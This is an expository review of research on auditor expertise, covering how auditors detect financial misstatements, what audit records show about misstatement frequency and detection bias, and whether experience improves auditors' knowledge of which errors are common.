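# Audit expertise and the knowledge needed to detect financial misstatements

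## What auditors do and what they need to know

In a financial statement audit, accountants from outside a company examine its accounts and publish an opinion on whether they give a fair picture of the business. The company's own staff, called the preparers, keep the books and draw up the financial statements, which are the balance sheet, income statement, cash flow statement and explanatory notes. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the standards for audits of listed companies. Under *AS 1000*, the PCAOB's standard on auditors' general responsibilities, management is responsible for the statements and the auditor for the opinion on them. The auditor must also be independent of the company.

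Auditors look for misstatements, which are wrong or missing amounts or disclosures in the financial statements. Examples include recording a $40,000 sale as $400,000 and leaving out a note about a lawsuit the company expects to lose. The PCAOB's fraud standard, *AS 2401*, distinguishes fraud from error by intent. The inflated sale is an error if a clerk accidentally typed an extra zero, but fraud if a sales director added it to reach a target and mislead investors. Theft also counts as fraud for the auditor's purposes when it makes the financial statements materially wrong, for example when an employee gets the company to pay for goods that never arrived.

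Auditors must obtain "reasonable assurance" that the financial statements contain no material misstatement. AS 1000 describes this as a high level of assurance but not an absolute one, so auditors are not expected to find every misstatement. Materiality is the size above which a misstatement could change a reader's decision. For a company that earns $20 million a year, a $500 mistake in the postage account is immaterial, while $5 million of invented sales is material. Small misstatements can also add up to a material one.

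### One audit, from planning to opinion

An audit team examining a medium-sized maker of kitchen appliances would start by studying the business to work out where its accounts are likely to be wrong. The PCAOB's *AS 2110*, on assessing risk, mentions pressure to hit financial targets, accounting staff who lack the necessary skills, and information systems that fail to capture transactions accurately. The team would then need a way to divide up the accounts so it could decide how many hours to spend on each part.

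Auditors classify misstatements by both transaction cycle and audit objective. A transaction cycle is a group of related business transactions and accounts, such as sales, the debts that customers owe and the cash that they pay. An audit objective is the property of an entry that the auditor tests, such as whether a recorded sale really took place. Bonner, Libby and Nelson (1997), in *Audit Category Knowledge as a Precondition to Learning from Experience*, crossed three cycles with three objectives and chose one example of a misstatement for each combination.

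| Audit objective | Sales and receipts | Inventory and purchases | Investments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutoff: is the entry in the right period? | The company counts next year's sales in this year's revenue | The company wrongly dates a delivery of raw materials after year-end | The company records purchases of treasury bills in the wrong year |
| Validity: is the entry real? | The company records its bills to genuine customers twice in its books | The company records more finished goods than it received | The account includes investments that do not exist |
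| Valuation: is the amount right? | The company allows too little for customers who will not pay | The company keeps obsolete stock at its old value | The company fails to write securities down when their market price falls below cost |

Bonner and colleagues call all nine of these "errors", although somebody probably made up the non-existent investments on purpose. Researchers in this field often use the word this loosely. The US standards have their own, longer list of objectives, called assertions. The list in the PCAOB's *AS 1105*, on audit evidence, includes completeness (is anything missing?) and rights (does the company control the asset?).

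The auditor next tests the company's controls and the figures themselves. Controls are safeguards that should prevent or catch misstatements, such as a rule that a second person must approve each payment. To test the figures at the appliance maker, an auditor might match recorded sales to shipping documents, write to customers to confirm what they owe, recalculate the interest on a loan and watch the staff count the stock. Auditors usually check only a sample of items, so part of the skill is choosing what to test.

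An analytical procedure, by contrast, compares recorded figures or ratios with what the auditor would expect. Suppose the appliance maker's sales rose by 5% over the year while the money customers owed it rose by 40%. Invented sales could produce that pattern, because no customer ever pays for them. So could a large new customer who pays slowly, or a batch of January sales that someone entered in December. Because the ratio is the same in all three cases, the auditor has to think of the possible causes before testing any of them, and an auditor who has never heard of one is unlikely to test for it.

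Throughout the audit, the team keeps workpapers that record what it tested, found and concluded. One workpaper might list 60 invoices, the shipping document that supports each, the two that did not match and why the auditor considered the mismatches harmless. Reviewers depend on this record. Davis and Solomon (1989) write in *Experience, Expertise and Expert-Performance Research in Public Accounting* that more senior members of the team check the work as it proceeds, and that a partner from outside the team examines selected judgments near the end. So most of the people who approve an audit are judging a colleague's account of the evidence, and that colleague was already judging the preparers' account of the business.

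An audit ends with the auditors' opinion on the financial statements. Auditors may give an unqualified, or "clean", opinion, which is what companies want, only when they have enough evidence that the statements are fair in all material respects. If they cannot get enough evidence, they must decline to give an opinion or withdraw from the audit.

### Who does the work

Audit firms have a steep hierarchy. Staff auditors, the newest, do much of the detailed testing. Seniors run the daily work and check what the staff have done. Managers plan and review audits, often several at a time, and the engagement partner is responsible for the whole audit. Bonner (1990), in *Experience Effects in Auditing*, put managers' experience at about five to seven years and used staff with two years as the inexperienced group. Seniors' experience falls between the two. Partners in large firms have usually worked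 for ten years or more.

Auditors at different ranks also practise different tasks. According to Bonner, auditors with two years of experience have had plenty of training and some practice in assessing controls, but little or none of either in assessing the risk that an analytical procedure will miss a misstatement. Five more years would greatly improve their ability to assess that risk but might add little to their ability to assess controls.

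### The Libby and Luft model

Robert Libby and Joan Luft gave this line of research its standard framework. Libby and Luft (1993), in *Determinants of judgment performance in accounting settings*, explained how well an accountant performs by four things: ability, knowledge, motivation and environment. Experience comes in one step earlier, as a source of knowledge. The model fits in two lines:

*knowledge = g(ability, experience, motivation, environment)*

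*performance = f(knowledge, ability, motivation, environment)*

Ability here means general reasoning power, which helps auditors both learn from experience and use what they have learned. The environment includes deadlines, supervision and the difficulty of the task. The model does not specify the relationships g and f, so experiments are needed to determine how much an extra year of experience adds to knowledge and how far ability can make up for a gap in knowledge.

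The second line does not include experience. Ten years of audits improve an auditor's performance on a task only if they taught something the task requires. If two auditors have three years' experience each, one with banks and the other with manufacturers, the one who audited banks will have had little practice with inventory like the appliance maker's.

Researchers have divided auditors' knowledge into narrower kinds that they can measure. Error frequency knowledge is knowing how often each kind of error occurs. According to Bonner and colleagues, if errors are more common in inventory than elsewhere, a planner who knows this will, other things equal, give inventory more of the audit hours. Category knowledge is knowing which errors belong together by transaction cycle or audit objective. An auditor who has it could fill in the table above from memory. Both kinds can be task-specific, which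 means they help with one audit task but not with audit tasks in general.

Bonner and Sprinkle (2002) noted that money has widely varying effects on effort and often fails to improve performance, and that studies of accounting tasks also have mixed results. Under the model, one possible reason is that a bonus may make an auditor spend longer examining the jump in customers' debts but will not supply an explanation the auditor never learned.

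Some evidence that knowledge is central predates the model. In *Determinants of Auditor Expertise*, Bonner and Lewis (1990) gave auditors several audit tasks and tested whether measures of knowledge and innate ability explained performance better than a simple measure of general experience. More experienced auditors did better on average, but knowledge and ability better explained the differences between individuals. The study compared auditors at a single point in time, so it cannot establish how the better ones acquired their knowledge. It does suggest that researchers looking for expertise should test knowledge directly rather than count years of experience.

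### Why years of service are a poor measure

Most early studies nevertheless measured expertise by years of experience, and their results puzzled people. Firms pay experienced auditors more and give them harder work. Yet Libby (1995) recalled in *The role of knowledge and memory in audit judgment* that researchers had not found that experienced auditors consistently performed better.

The tasks partly explain this. Bonner describes a 1980 experiment by Ashton and Brown, who asked auditors with one, two, and three or more years of experience to evaluate a company's payroll controls. Experience did not correlate significantly with their measures of performance. Auditors at every level gave most weight to separation of duties, the principle that no one person should control a whole transaction, which is one of the first things auditing students learn. The researchers also chose the cues, the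 pieces of information on which the auditors were to base their judgments, so the auditors did not have to find them. In a real audit, finding the cues is part of the job, and Bonner argued that experience may help most there.

The measures of experience were also crude. Davis and Solomon found that "experienced" could mean anyone employed by an audit firm, anyone with more than three years' experience, or only partners. They also doubted that skill rises steadily with seniority. A partner who last documented a company's controls many years ago may have forgotten some of how to do it, and may be no better at it than a senior who does it every month. Performance on such a task could therefore rise with years of service and then fall.

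Davis and Solomon accepted only a weak version of the argument that competition between firms removes auditors with poor judgment before they become managers. They thought competition probably guarantees some minimum of competence, but that firms also promote people who bring in clients or who quickly reach judgments they can defend. More recent work fits their view. *The Role of Tacit Knowledge in Auditor Expertise and Human Capital Development* (Bol et al., 2018) found that firms reward tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people seldom put into words, with better evaluations and promotion prospects and larger bonuses, even among inexperienced auditors. Such know-how may well make someone a better auditor, but a promotion that partly rewards it does not measure only skill at finding misstatements.

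Davis and Solomon worried most about how auditors learn. Practice improves judgment when people find out how their judgments turned out, but auditors often find out late or never. If an auditor misses a misstatement and nobody else discovers it, the auditor will remember the audit as a success.

### When nobody knows the right answer

Researchers face the same difficulty. Some of an auditor's predictions can be checked against outcomes. For example, a firm that estimates an audit at 900 hours will learn how many it took. But Davis and Solomon pointed out that there is no correct value for how reliable a control system is or where to set materiality. Researchers therefore needed a substitute for accuracy, and one of the most common was consensus, or agreement between auditors. In *A review of expertise in auditing*, Mohd Iskandar (2003) lists consensus among the measures used in early studies,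 along with how auditors weighted cues, how well they understood their own weighting and how stable their judgments were. Firms and standard-setters similarly used the judgments of experienced auditors as the benchmark for their policies.

High agreement among auditors is good evidence of accuracy only if there is already reason to think they are more often right than wrong. If a question has a right answer and most auditors know it, they will agree, but auditors can also agree on a wrong answer. Suppose two auditors independently answer the same yes-or-no question, and each has a probability *p* of being right. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the probability of agreement is *p*² + (1 − *p*)². They agree 82% of the time when *p* is 0.9, 50% of the time when *p* is 0.5, and 82% of the time again when *p* is 0.1.

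Auditors sometimes fall at the low-accuracy end of that curve. In *The relation between consensus and accuracy in low-to-moderate accuracy tasks*, Davis, Kennedy and Maines (2000) asked auditors to estimate how often errors occur in three industries, a task they were known to perform with only low to moderate accuracy. In manufacturing, the auditors who agreed more with others were also more accurate, whatever their experience. In natural resources this held only for auditors with more than 12 months in the industry, and in banking only for those with more than 36. Less experienced auditors in these two industries seem to have made the same educated guess, that errors there followed the manufacturing pattern, so they agreed with one another but their accuracy was low.

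Experienced auditors may agree with one another more than novices do because they know more, or only because they have taken the same training courses. This affects how much we can conclude from the early studies. Studies of accuracy need a task with a known answer. Researchers can seed a set of accounts with an error and see who finds it, or compare auditors' beliefs with records of misstatements found in real audits.

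Under AS 1000, auditors should become competent through a combination of academic education, supervised professional experience in accounting and auditing, and continuing training. The standard does not specify what each of these teaches or whether one can replace another. This leaves open what someone who only judges accounts needs to have learned, and how.

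## What audit records show about misstatements

Since the 1970s, large audit firms have let researchers count the misstatements recorded in their workpapers. The first counts were for statisticians, who were testing sampling methods for auditors and had little evidence of how often real accounts were wrong or by how much. Later researchers hoped to help auditors plan their audits. The counts do not separate fraud from error, probably because auditors report so little fraud.

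### Where misstatements turn up, and why

Hylas and Ashton (1982) examined 152 audits by Peat Marwick Mitchell, a forerunner of KPMG, and found 281 misstatements that required an adjustment, meaning a correction to the draft statements. Caster, Massey and Wright (2000) summarise the results in *Research on the Nature, Characteristics, and Causes of Accounting Errors*. Misstatements were most common in inventory, money owed by customers, property and equipment, and money owed to suppliers. Only about 9% of them exceeded 2% of the company's total assets. Larger companies had lower error rates. The two most common causes were personnel problems and cut-off or accrual errors, such as leaving out December's electricity bill because it arrived in January.

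Two larger studies looked at the conditions in which misstatements occur. Kreutzfeldt and Wallace (1986) found 1,506 misstatements in 260 Arthur Andersen audits. Misstatements were larger and more numerous where management's controls were weak and where the company was short of profit or cash. Houghton and Fogarty (1991) collected 2,272 misstatements from 480 audits by Deloitte, Haskins & Sells. Of these, 64% involved transactions that the company handled outside its routine systems, such as year-end estimates of bad debts. Auditors could have predicted another 10% from what they knew about the industry, the business and its past errors.

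Caster and colleagues noted that auditors had cut their samples of routine transactions from more than 100 items to 25 or 30, reasoning that automated systems seldom get such entries wrong. The researchers doubted that the smaller samples were safe, because preparers who know that auditors barely test routine transactions could hide misstatements there.

The most detailed later figures are from Norway. Austen, Eilifsen and Messier (2003), in *Auditor Detected Misstatements and the Effect of Information Technology*, asked six audit firms for details of their 1997 audits and received details of 58 that had at least one misstatement. These audits had 717 misstatements, or about 12 each, compared with fewer than two in the Hylas and Ashton sample. The two counts are not directly comparable, because Hylas and Ashton counted only misstatements that required adjustment, while the Norwegian total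 includes entries that only moved an amount from one line to another and 180 corrections that the companies themselves requested.

Eilifsen and Messier reviewed the earlier studies in 2000. Austen and colleagues describe that research as showing that most detected misstatements occur in a small number of accounts and that problems with staff are a major cause. When auditors assigned each misstatement one main cause, they attributed 55% in a mid-1980s American sample and 52% in Norway to poor accounting knowledge, bad judgment or other staff problems.

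Bell and colleagues (1998) asked about causes in more detail, using audits from 1988, and the Norwegian study repeated many of their questions. Auditors could name several causes for one misstatement. They blamed wrong manual calculations for 40% of misstatements in the 1988 audits but only 8% in Norway. They blamed disagreement with management's judgment for 26% in 1988. In Norway they said that an appropriate control was missing in 47% of cases, up from 24% in the 1988 audits. Only 56% of the 1988 audits were of computerised companies, while every Norwegian company had at least partly computerised its accounts, which removed most of the arithmetic errors.

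The rise in missing controls is harder to explain. Austen and colleagues suggest that companies may have installed new systems faster than they added the controls to go with them. This is consistent with their sample, in which auditors blamed missing controls for 53% of misstatements in computerised processes and 37% in other processes. But the two studies also differ in country, decade and number of audit firms, and the recorded causes are auditors' opinions, partly reconstructed afterwards.

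### What first reveals a misstatement

Auditors often suspect a misstatement before they have tested anything in detail. *Identifying Audit Adjustments with Attention-Directing Procedures* (Wright and Ashton, 1989) examined 368 adjustments that auditors at one large firm had proposed in 186 audits. About half were first identified through one of three inexpensive procedures: asking the company's staff, recalling the previous year's errors, or performing an analytical procedure. Even very simple analytical procedures were effective, such as comparing this year's balance with last year's.

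| What first revealed the misstatement | Wright and Ashton, 1984–85 data (%) | Austen and colleagues, 1997 data (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the company's staff | 13.3 | 14.2 |
| Analytical procedures | 15.5 | 7.8 |
| Expectations from the previous year | 21.5 | 6.9 |
| *All three together* | *50.3* | *28.9* |
| Detailed tests of entries and documents | 47.5 | 61.9 |
| Confirmations from outside parties | Not reported | 5.0 |
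| Watching the inventory count | Not reported | 3.2 |
| Other | 2.2 | 0.9 |

All three procedures depend on what the auditor already knows. Most of the studies suggest that auditors first find a third to a half of known misstatements through these procedures. If so, an auditor who can only carry out prescribed tests will miss some misstatements.

Austen and colleagues attribute the lower Norwegian figure to auditors' reluctance to rely on computer controls. Auditors who did not rely on them most often said that detailed testing was more effective or efficient. Yet within the Norwegian sample, the two kinds of procedure were equally likely to reveal a misstatement in computerised and non-computerised processes, so computerisation may not be the reason. Neither study reports how many hours auditors spent on each procedure. If the Norwegian auditors did more detailed testing, that testing would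 have revealed a larger share of the misstatements even if it was no better at finding them.

The most useful procedure also depends on the strength of the company's controls. Wright and Ashton found that procedures using the company's own accounting data were more informative when controls were strong, while auditors found relatively more errors using evidence from outside the accounting records when controls were weak. This makes sense, because comparing two unreliable figures does little to show whether either is right.

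### How large they are, and in which direction

Several studies found that companies tend to overstate sales and what customers owe them, and to understate the cost of the goods they sold and what they owe suppliers. All four mistakes make a company look healthier than it is. Inventory errors show no consistent direction, and the pattern has other exceptions. For example, Caster and colleagues cite a study which found that local Chinese companies in Hong Kong tended to overstate what they owed suppliers, because their systems did not allow for the prepayments customary there.

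The strongest evidence on the size of misstatements comes from *Does Auditing Reduce Bias in Financial Reporting?* (Kinney and Martin, 1994), which combined nine datasets covering more than 1,500 audits, including clients of all six of the largest firms. Auditors' adjustments overwhelmingly reduced earnings and net assets. On average, the adjustments in an audit together reduced them by two to eight times the materiality threshold, the smallest total misstatement that would make the statements materially wrong. Kinney and Martin set this threshold at 5% of net income, or 0.5% of revenue or total assets. For a company with net income of $20 million before its audit, the 5% threshold is $1 million, so the adjustments would on average remove a total of $2 million to $8 million.

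The Norwegian figures are at the lower end of that range. The researchers asked about the five largest misstatements in each audit, and companies corrected 158 of these, which averaged $280,500. The corrections totaled about $760,000 per audit, roughly twice the auditors' average materiality of $373,000. The comparison is rough because it adds overstatements and understatements together instead of netting them.

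Kinney and Martin conclude that without audits, these companies' reports would have tended to show materially inflated earnings and assets. Their data show that auditors remove large amounts of profit from draft accounts, but it is less clear that companies would have published the same drafts if they had not expected an audit. Some preparers may leave difficult entries to the auditor, and the 180 corrections that Norwegian companies requested suggest that the books were sometimes unfinished when the audit began.

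Hylas and Ashton, by contrast, found that the effects on income were evenly split between overstatement and understatement. The findings may differ because overstatements can be much larger than understatements even when the two are equally common. Controls may also matter. In an abstract of their 1996 study, Wright and Wright report that companies with strong controls more often overstated assets and liabilities, while those with weaker controls more often understated them. Companies with weaker controls also had more routine errors.

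### More recent records

Much of the recent evidence is from Singapore, whose accounting regulator, ACRA, commissioned two studies of the adjustments that auditors propose. *Audit Adjustments Matter* (Suwardy and Lim, 2022) describes the first, which covered the 2013 audits of 257 listed companies. Auditors proposed 3,222 adjustments totalling S$34 billion, and 89% ended up in the published statements. In the second study, of 412 companies from 2018 to 2020, auditors proposed more than S$78 billion of adjustments. Most of these corrected factual errors or amounts in the wrong category, and far fewer involved differences of judgment (ACRA, 2022). The totals are large partly because moving a balance from one line to another counts at its full value, even if profit does not change.

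Singapore also makes some corrections public, because most listed companies there publish unaudited results first and must announce any material difference once the audit is complete. *The Implementation Challenges of New Accounting Standards*, a working paper on these announcements, covers non-financial companies from 2010 to 2024. It uses a language model to extract the corrections, with an error rate below 5% in a sample checked by hand. Companies announced material corrections in 790 of 7,524 company-years, or 10.5%. This is far lower than the share of audits with any misstatement because it excludes immaterial misstatements and those that auditors corrected before the first announcement.

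The working paper also shows that error frequencies can change quickly. In 2019 a new standard required companies to put nearly all their leases on the balance sheet, and the share of companies announcing lease-related corrections rose from 1.2% before the change to 5.7% afterwards. A 2013 standard on fair value, which mostly gathered existing rules in one place, produced no significant rise. An auditor who had learned from twenty years of audits that lease errors were rare would have been wrong in 2019.

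Companies do not correct every misstatement their auditors find. Norwegian companies waived about a third of the largest ones, usually the smaller amounts among them. In *The Costs of Waiving Audit Adjustments*, Choudhary, Merkley and Schipper (2022) studied a large sample of American audits that the PCAOB had inspected. They found that waived adjustments were associated with material misstatements and with more proposed adjustments the following year. Waiving may not have caused the later problems, since companies with poor accounting may both waive more adjustments and make more misstatements. Still, the association gives auditors a reason to remember the misstatements a company left in place as well as those it corrected.

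### The errors that auditors miss

All these studies include only misstatements that somebody found, which is a serious weakness. Caster and colleagues distinguish the process that generates errors from the process that detects them. Complicated transactions, weak controls and untrained staff generate errors. Whether auditors detect them depends on how risky they judge each account to be, which tests they plan and how well they carry those tests out. If auditors find few errors in an account, it may contain few errors, or they may have tested it badly.

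Auditors send customers letters called confirmations to check what they owe. Experiments with these letters show how large the gap can be between the errors that exist and those that customers report. Customers should answer a "positive" confirmation whether or not the stated balance is right, and a "negative" one only if it is wrong. On a "blank" one, they fill in the balance themselves. Researchers can change some of the balances before the letters go out and then see which changes the customers report.

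Warren (1974) seeded errors in about 70% of a sample of accounts at the Michigan State University Credit Union, overstating or understating the balance by 5% or 10%. Negative confirmations were the least informative, because silence can mean that the customer agrees, did not look or threw the letter away. Customers also treated errors in their favour differently from errors against them.

Four later studies, the last published in 2001, found the same thing. Across the five, researchers seeded equal numbers of overstatements and understatements, and confirmations detected more of the overstatements. Customers have much more reason to report a bill that is too high than one that is too low. In one of the studies (Caster, 1990), customers detected and reported only 47% of the seeded errors.

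A small calculation shows what this does to the records. Let *a* be the true share of errors that are overstatements, *d*₁ the chance of detecting an overstatement and *d*₂ the chance of detecting an understatement. Then:

*recorded share of overstatements = a·d₁ / (a·d₁ + (1 − a)·d₂)*

Suppose a company's books contain 50 overstatements and 50 understatements, and customers report 32 of the overstatements and 15 of the understatements. The split is invented, but the total of 47 matches Caster's detection rate. Overstatements would then make up 68% of the errors in the workpapers, although they are only half of the errors in the books. Collecting more workpapers from companies like this would make researchers more confident in the 68% figure without correcting it.

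So the finding that companies mostly overstate what customers owe may partly reflect which errors customers report. This evidence does not justify dismissing the whole pattern, however. Auditors also test these balances in other ways, such as checking what customers later paid, though Caster and colleagues knew of no study of whether those tests catch the understatements that customers don't report. Confirmations were also the first sign of only 5% of the Norwegian misstatements, so their bias alone could not have distorted that whole sample very much. There is little comparable evidence for most other procedures. Researchers do not know, for example, whether watching a stock count reveals overstatements and understatements of stock equally well.

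Auditors' own expectations can distort the records in a similar way. If they judge a company to be low-risk, they may test it less, find fewer errors and so appear to have been right. Caster and colleagues call this a possible self-fulfilling prophecy. They also cite studies by Mock and Wright in which audit plans varied surprisingly little with the client's risk. If auditors run much the same tests on every client, their expectations are less likely to distort the records, but the tests may be poorly suited to risky clients.

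Auditors also distort the record when they treat an error in a sample as a one-off. An auditor who finds two wrong invoices among 60 should usually ask how many more there are among the thousands nobody checked. If the auditor wrongly decides the two were special cases, the workpapers will show only those two.

Some missed errors surface later. A company that discovers a serious misstatement in its published accounts must tell investors not to rely on them and issue corrected figures. The PCAOB's *Financial Restatements and Auditor Turnover* (2025) reports that in the United States from 2005 to 2024, the auditor-change rate was 29% among companies with restatements of this kind and averaged 11% among companies generally. New auditors may notice errors their predecessors missed, though companies in difficulty may also have other reasons to change auditors. These restatements include only the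 misstatements that someone eventually discovered.

Researchers could test directly what auditors miss by auditing every transaction in an account that has already had a normal audit. Caster and colleagues proposed this, along with full audit simulations containing seeded errors. Both are expensive, but they would give researchers a much better idea of how many errors there were to find.

### Learning from a filtered sample

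An individual auditor's experience has the same gap, because it includes only the errors that somebody found. Bonner and colleagues treat error frequencies as something auditors learn from this experience. But an auditor who has relied on customer confirmations for ten years will have seen more overstatements than understatements even if the two are equally common, and more years of the same work will not correct the impression that overstatements are more common.

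Experience can also reinforce the bias by influencing where auditors look next. In Wright and Ashton's sample, expectations from the previous year first alerted auditors to more than a fifth of the adjustments. Relying on these expectations is sensible because companies often repeat their mistakes, but if the team missed an error last year, it has no such expectation and is less likely to look for that error this year.

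In 1994, Nelson suggested giving auditors summaries of error frequencies from many audits. The summaries would help auditors who have seen only a handful of companies, and could warn auditors about errors they have never met. Caster and colleagues were wary because the summaries would pass on any bias in what auditors detect. They wanted evidence that recorded error rates matched actual ones before firms taught the recorded rates to their staff. Researchers face a similar problem when they test auditors' knowledge of error frequencies against the same records, since an auditor could score well by knowing which errors auditors usually find rather than which errors usually occur.

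## How well auditors know which errors are common

Auditors need to know which errors are common because two different errors can produce the same figures. Suppose a company has sales of $10.0 million, cost of sales of $6.0 million and $1.0 million in receivables, the money its customers owe. Its gross margin, the share of sales left after the cost of the goods, is 40%. Dividing receivables by sales and multiplying by 365 gives 36.5 "receivable days", so customers owe about five weeks' worth of sales.

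If a clerk books $0.5 million of next year's sales in December, the company records no cost for the goods because they are still in the warehouse. If the clerk instead bills customers twice for $0.5 million of goods, the company records no extra cost because the goods left the warehouse only once.

| $ million, except ratios | Correct books | Next year's sales booked early | Customers billed twice |
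|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 10.0 | 10.5 | 10.5 |
| Cost of sales | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Receivables | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Gross margin | 40% | 42.9% | 42.9% |
| Receivable days | 36.5 | 52.1 | 52.1 |

The ratios rule out some explanations. If the company had really sold another $0.5 million of goods to a customer who has not paid yet, receivable days would be just as high, but the company would also have recorded about $0.3 million of extra cost, and the margin would have stayed at 40%. The ratios cannot help the auditor choose between early booking and double billing. For that, the auditor needs the base rate of each error, which is how often it occurs in companies like this one.

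Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows how much base rates matter. Let *E* stand for early booking, *D* for double billing and *R* for the ratios:

*P(E | R) = P(R | E)·P(E) / [P(R | E)·P(E) + P(R | D)·P(D)]*

The left-hand side is the probability of early booking given the ratios. Both errors produce exactly these ratios, so P(R | E) and P(R | D) are equal and cancel out. If early booking is four times as common as double billing, and no other error could explain the ratios, the probability of early booking is 4/(4 + 1), or 80%. An auditor who wrongly believed the two errors were equally common would put it at 50%.

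Knowing which error is more common helps the auditor decide which test to run first. To find early booking, the auditor compares invoices from around the year-end with shipping documents. To find double billing, the auditor searches the whole year for pairs of invoices that cover one shipment. Suppose each test takes ten hours and never misses its error. An auditor who tests for early booking first will need 12 hours on average, because the other test is necessary only 20% of the time. Starting with double billing would take 18 hours on average.

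The 80% also depends on the list of possible causes being complete. Invented sales would produce the same ratios, and if they were as common as double billing, the probability of early booking would fall to 4/6, or 67%. So the auditor needs to know the possible causes and how common each one is. Experience seems to improve these two kinds of knowledge to different degrees.

### Which errors come to mind

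When auditors try to explain a strange ratio, they tend to suggest the errors they believe are more common. Bonner and colleagues attribute this finding to two studies of the explanations auditors generate, Libby's (1985) *Availability and the Generation of Hypotheses in Analytical Review* and Libby and Frederick's (1990) *Experience and the Ability to Explain Audit Findings*.

Psychologists use "availability" to mean how easily something comes to mind. An auditor may think of early booking before double billing because it is easier to remember, without deliberately comparing the two. Auditors can also deliberately consider how often errors occur. Nelson, Libby and Bonner (1995), in *Knowledge Structure and the Estimation of Conditional Probabilities in Audit Planning*, cite a 1990 study by Waller in which experienced auditors' spoken reasoning showed that they sometimes did so.

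This link between beliefs and suggestions doesn't show that the beliefs are correct. People often judge how common something is by how easily they can recall an example. An auditor who once spent a month sorting out duplicated invoices may think of double billing quickly and believe it is common, even if it is rare elsewhere.

### Learning frequencies from examples

Bonner and colleagues describe psychologists' account of how people could learn frequencies without trying to. Each event leaves its own trace in memory, and someone who later needs an estimate adds up the traces for each type of event and compares the totals. Early theorists thought this learning was automatic and unaffected by ability, motivation or intention, but later researchers have disputed this. If the early theorists were right, auditors would get better at judging how often errors occur simply by encountering enough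 of them at work.

Auditors can learn about errors by finding them, hearing comments from superiors, discussing other audits with colleagues and studying cases in training. These sources are unlikely to reflect the true frequencies of errors equally well. Colleagues may prefer to talk about unusual audits, and a firm may choose a training case because it is instructive.

To test learning directly, researchers have to control what people see. Butt (1988) used a slide projector to present errors one at a time, showing some more often than others. Nelson and colleagues used a similar method on computers. Their 47 participants were auditors from one of the six largest firms, with an average of 3.26 years' experience. The auditors saw nine errors in 49 presentations of ten seconds each. The rarest error appeared once and the most common 16 times. The researchers told the auditors to remember the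 errors but did not mention frequencies. Even so, when the auditors later estimated how often each category of error had appeared, their estimates rose with the true numbers.

Auditors can pick up relative frequencies in about eight minutes without being told to count. Work by Butt and by Nelson also indicates that people can keep the frequencies they learn in an experiment separate from those they already knew. This is useful for researchers, and it suggests that an auditor who moves from auditing factories to auditing banks might be able to learn a new set of frequencies without confusing it with the old one. But frequencies are much harder to learn on the job than in a laboratory, because errors arrive months apart, mixed with everything else the auditor has to remember, and many are never discovered.

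Butt's work is also relevant to giving auditors summaries of error frequencies from many audits. Bonner and colleagues cite Butt and Nelson for the finding that people tend to learn frequencies less accurately from summary statistics than from individual examples, and can use what they learn from summaries in fewer kinds of thinking. A table might be enough for an auditor who can look at it while planning. A firm that wants its staff to recall common errors unprompted may do better to show them many individual errors in realistic proportions.

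### What auditors gain with experience

Several studies found that experienced auditors know more about errors. Tirta and Sholihin (2004) review this work in *The Effects of Experience and Task-Specific Knowledge on Auditors' Performance* and include Butt's experiment among the studies in which experience helped. They report that the experienced auditors studied by Libby and Frederick had more complete knowledge of financial statement errors and suggested more accurate explanations for audit findings. Auditors with more complete knowledge have more possible causes to test.

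Tubbs (1992), in *The Effect of Experience on the Auditor's Organization and Amount of Knowledge*, asked 95 people at four levels of experience to list errors that would occur in the sales, receivables and cash receipts of a typical wholesaler or manufacturer. They had 15 minutes to write down as many as they could. People with more auditing experience recalled more errors, including more atypical ones, and wrote down fewer incorrect items.

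The finding about atypical errors fits research, cited by Tirta and Sholihin, showing that people learn the most typical members of a category first and recall them more often later. How typical something seems depends partly on how often people see it or talk about it. A new auditor would therefore know about early booking from a textbook or a first audit, but might learn about atypical errors only after some years. Choo and Trotman (1991) likewise found that experienced auditors recalled more atypical items than inexperienced auditors did.

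Tubbs also tested which features of an error people treat as important. He expected both the department where the error occurred and the control objective it violated to matter more with experience. People at all levels of experience paid attention to both, but only the objective seemed to become more important with experience. Objectives are closer to the causes of errors than departments are. In two validity errors from different departments, for example, somebody recorded an entry that should not be there, and an auditor who notices this can use similar tests for both.

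All of this is good evidence that auditors' knowledge of errors grows, but weaker evidence about whether they know how common each error is. An auditor can list "customers billed twice" without knowing whether it happens a quarter or a fortieth as often as early booking.

### Ashton's less encouraging results

Ashton (1991) studied how accurately auditors judge the frequency of specific errors. As Tirta and Sholihin summarise the study, accuracy did not correlate with the number of months an auditor had worked in auditing. Auditors seemed to know only the most frequent causes and effects of errors. Their knowledge of effects varied, but neither total audit experience nor experience in the relevant industry explained the differences. Ashton also found that even the most experienced auditors had limited direct experience of errors.

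Ashton compared auditors to doctors. A radiologist performs one kind of task repeatedly, a cardiac specialist uses many techniques on one system of the body, and a general practitioner diagnoses and treats many illnesses, so "expert" means something different for each. Ashton argued that to the extent that auditors are like general practitioners, nobody should assume their expertise covers every task, industry and size of company.

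Much of the apparent conflict between Ashton and the other studies arises because they measured different things. Tubbs counted the errors that people could recall, Libby and Frederick assessed explanations, and Ashton assessed estimates of frequency. Someone could learn about dozens of unusual errors over twenty years of audits and still be unable to rank them by how often they occur. On this reading, more experienced auditors would make better lists of possible errors than beginners but would be little better at judging how likely each one is.

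### Why more audits might not mean better estimates

It is still surprising that experience did not help at all with Ashton's task. One explanation is that auditors see too few errors to learn from. The audits that Hylas and Ashton examined averaged 1.85 adjustments each. At that rate, an auditor who works on five audits a year for five years would come across about 46 adjustments, assuming colleagues mention every one they find. Suppose that 4% of all adjustments correct early booking and 1% correct double billing. About 29% of such auditors would come across double billing at least as often as early booking, or would come across neither.

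Doubling the career to ten years cuts that figure to about 14%. So if auditors noticed and remembered every adjustment, more experience would still improve their estimates, though slowly. A shortage of errors can explain a weak relationship between experience and accuracy, but not the absence of one. Months of service may also be a poor measure of exposure, because a manager who spends most of the day on planning and client meetings may see very few errors first-hand in a year.

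Bonner's point that experience makes little difference when beginners already have the necessary knowledge also explains part of the result, since most auditors may learn the few most common errors early on. But it cannot explain all of it, because Ashton's auditors had gaps in their knowledge. It seems more likely that nearly all of them knew the common errors and hardly any knew how often the others occur, which would leave little difference between ranks.

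Industry experience is a more doubtful explanation. Ashton found that it did not account for differences in what auditors knew about error effects. Nine years later, Davis, Kennedy and Maines studied frequency estimates and found that, in banking, agreement between auditors was a sign of accuracy only among those with more than 36 months in the industry. This is compatible with Ashton's result, which concerned who knows more rather than when agreement indicates accuracy, but it gives some reason to think that time in an industry changes what auditors know about its errors.

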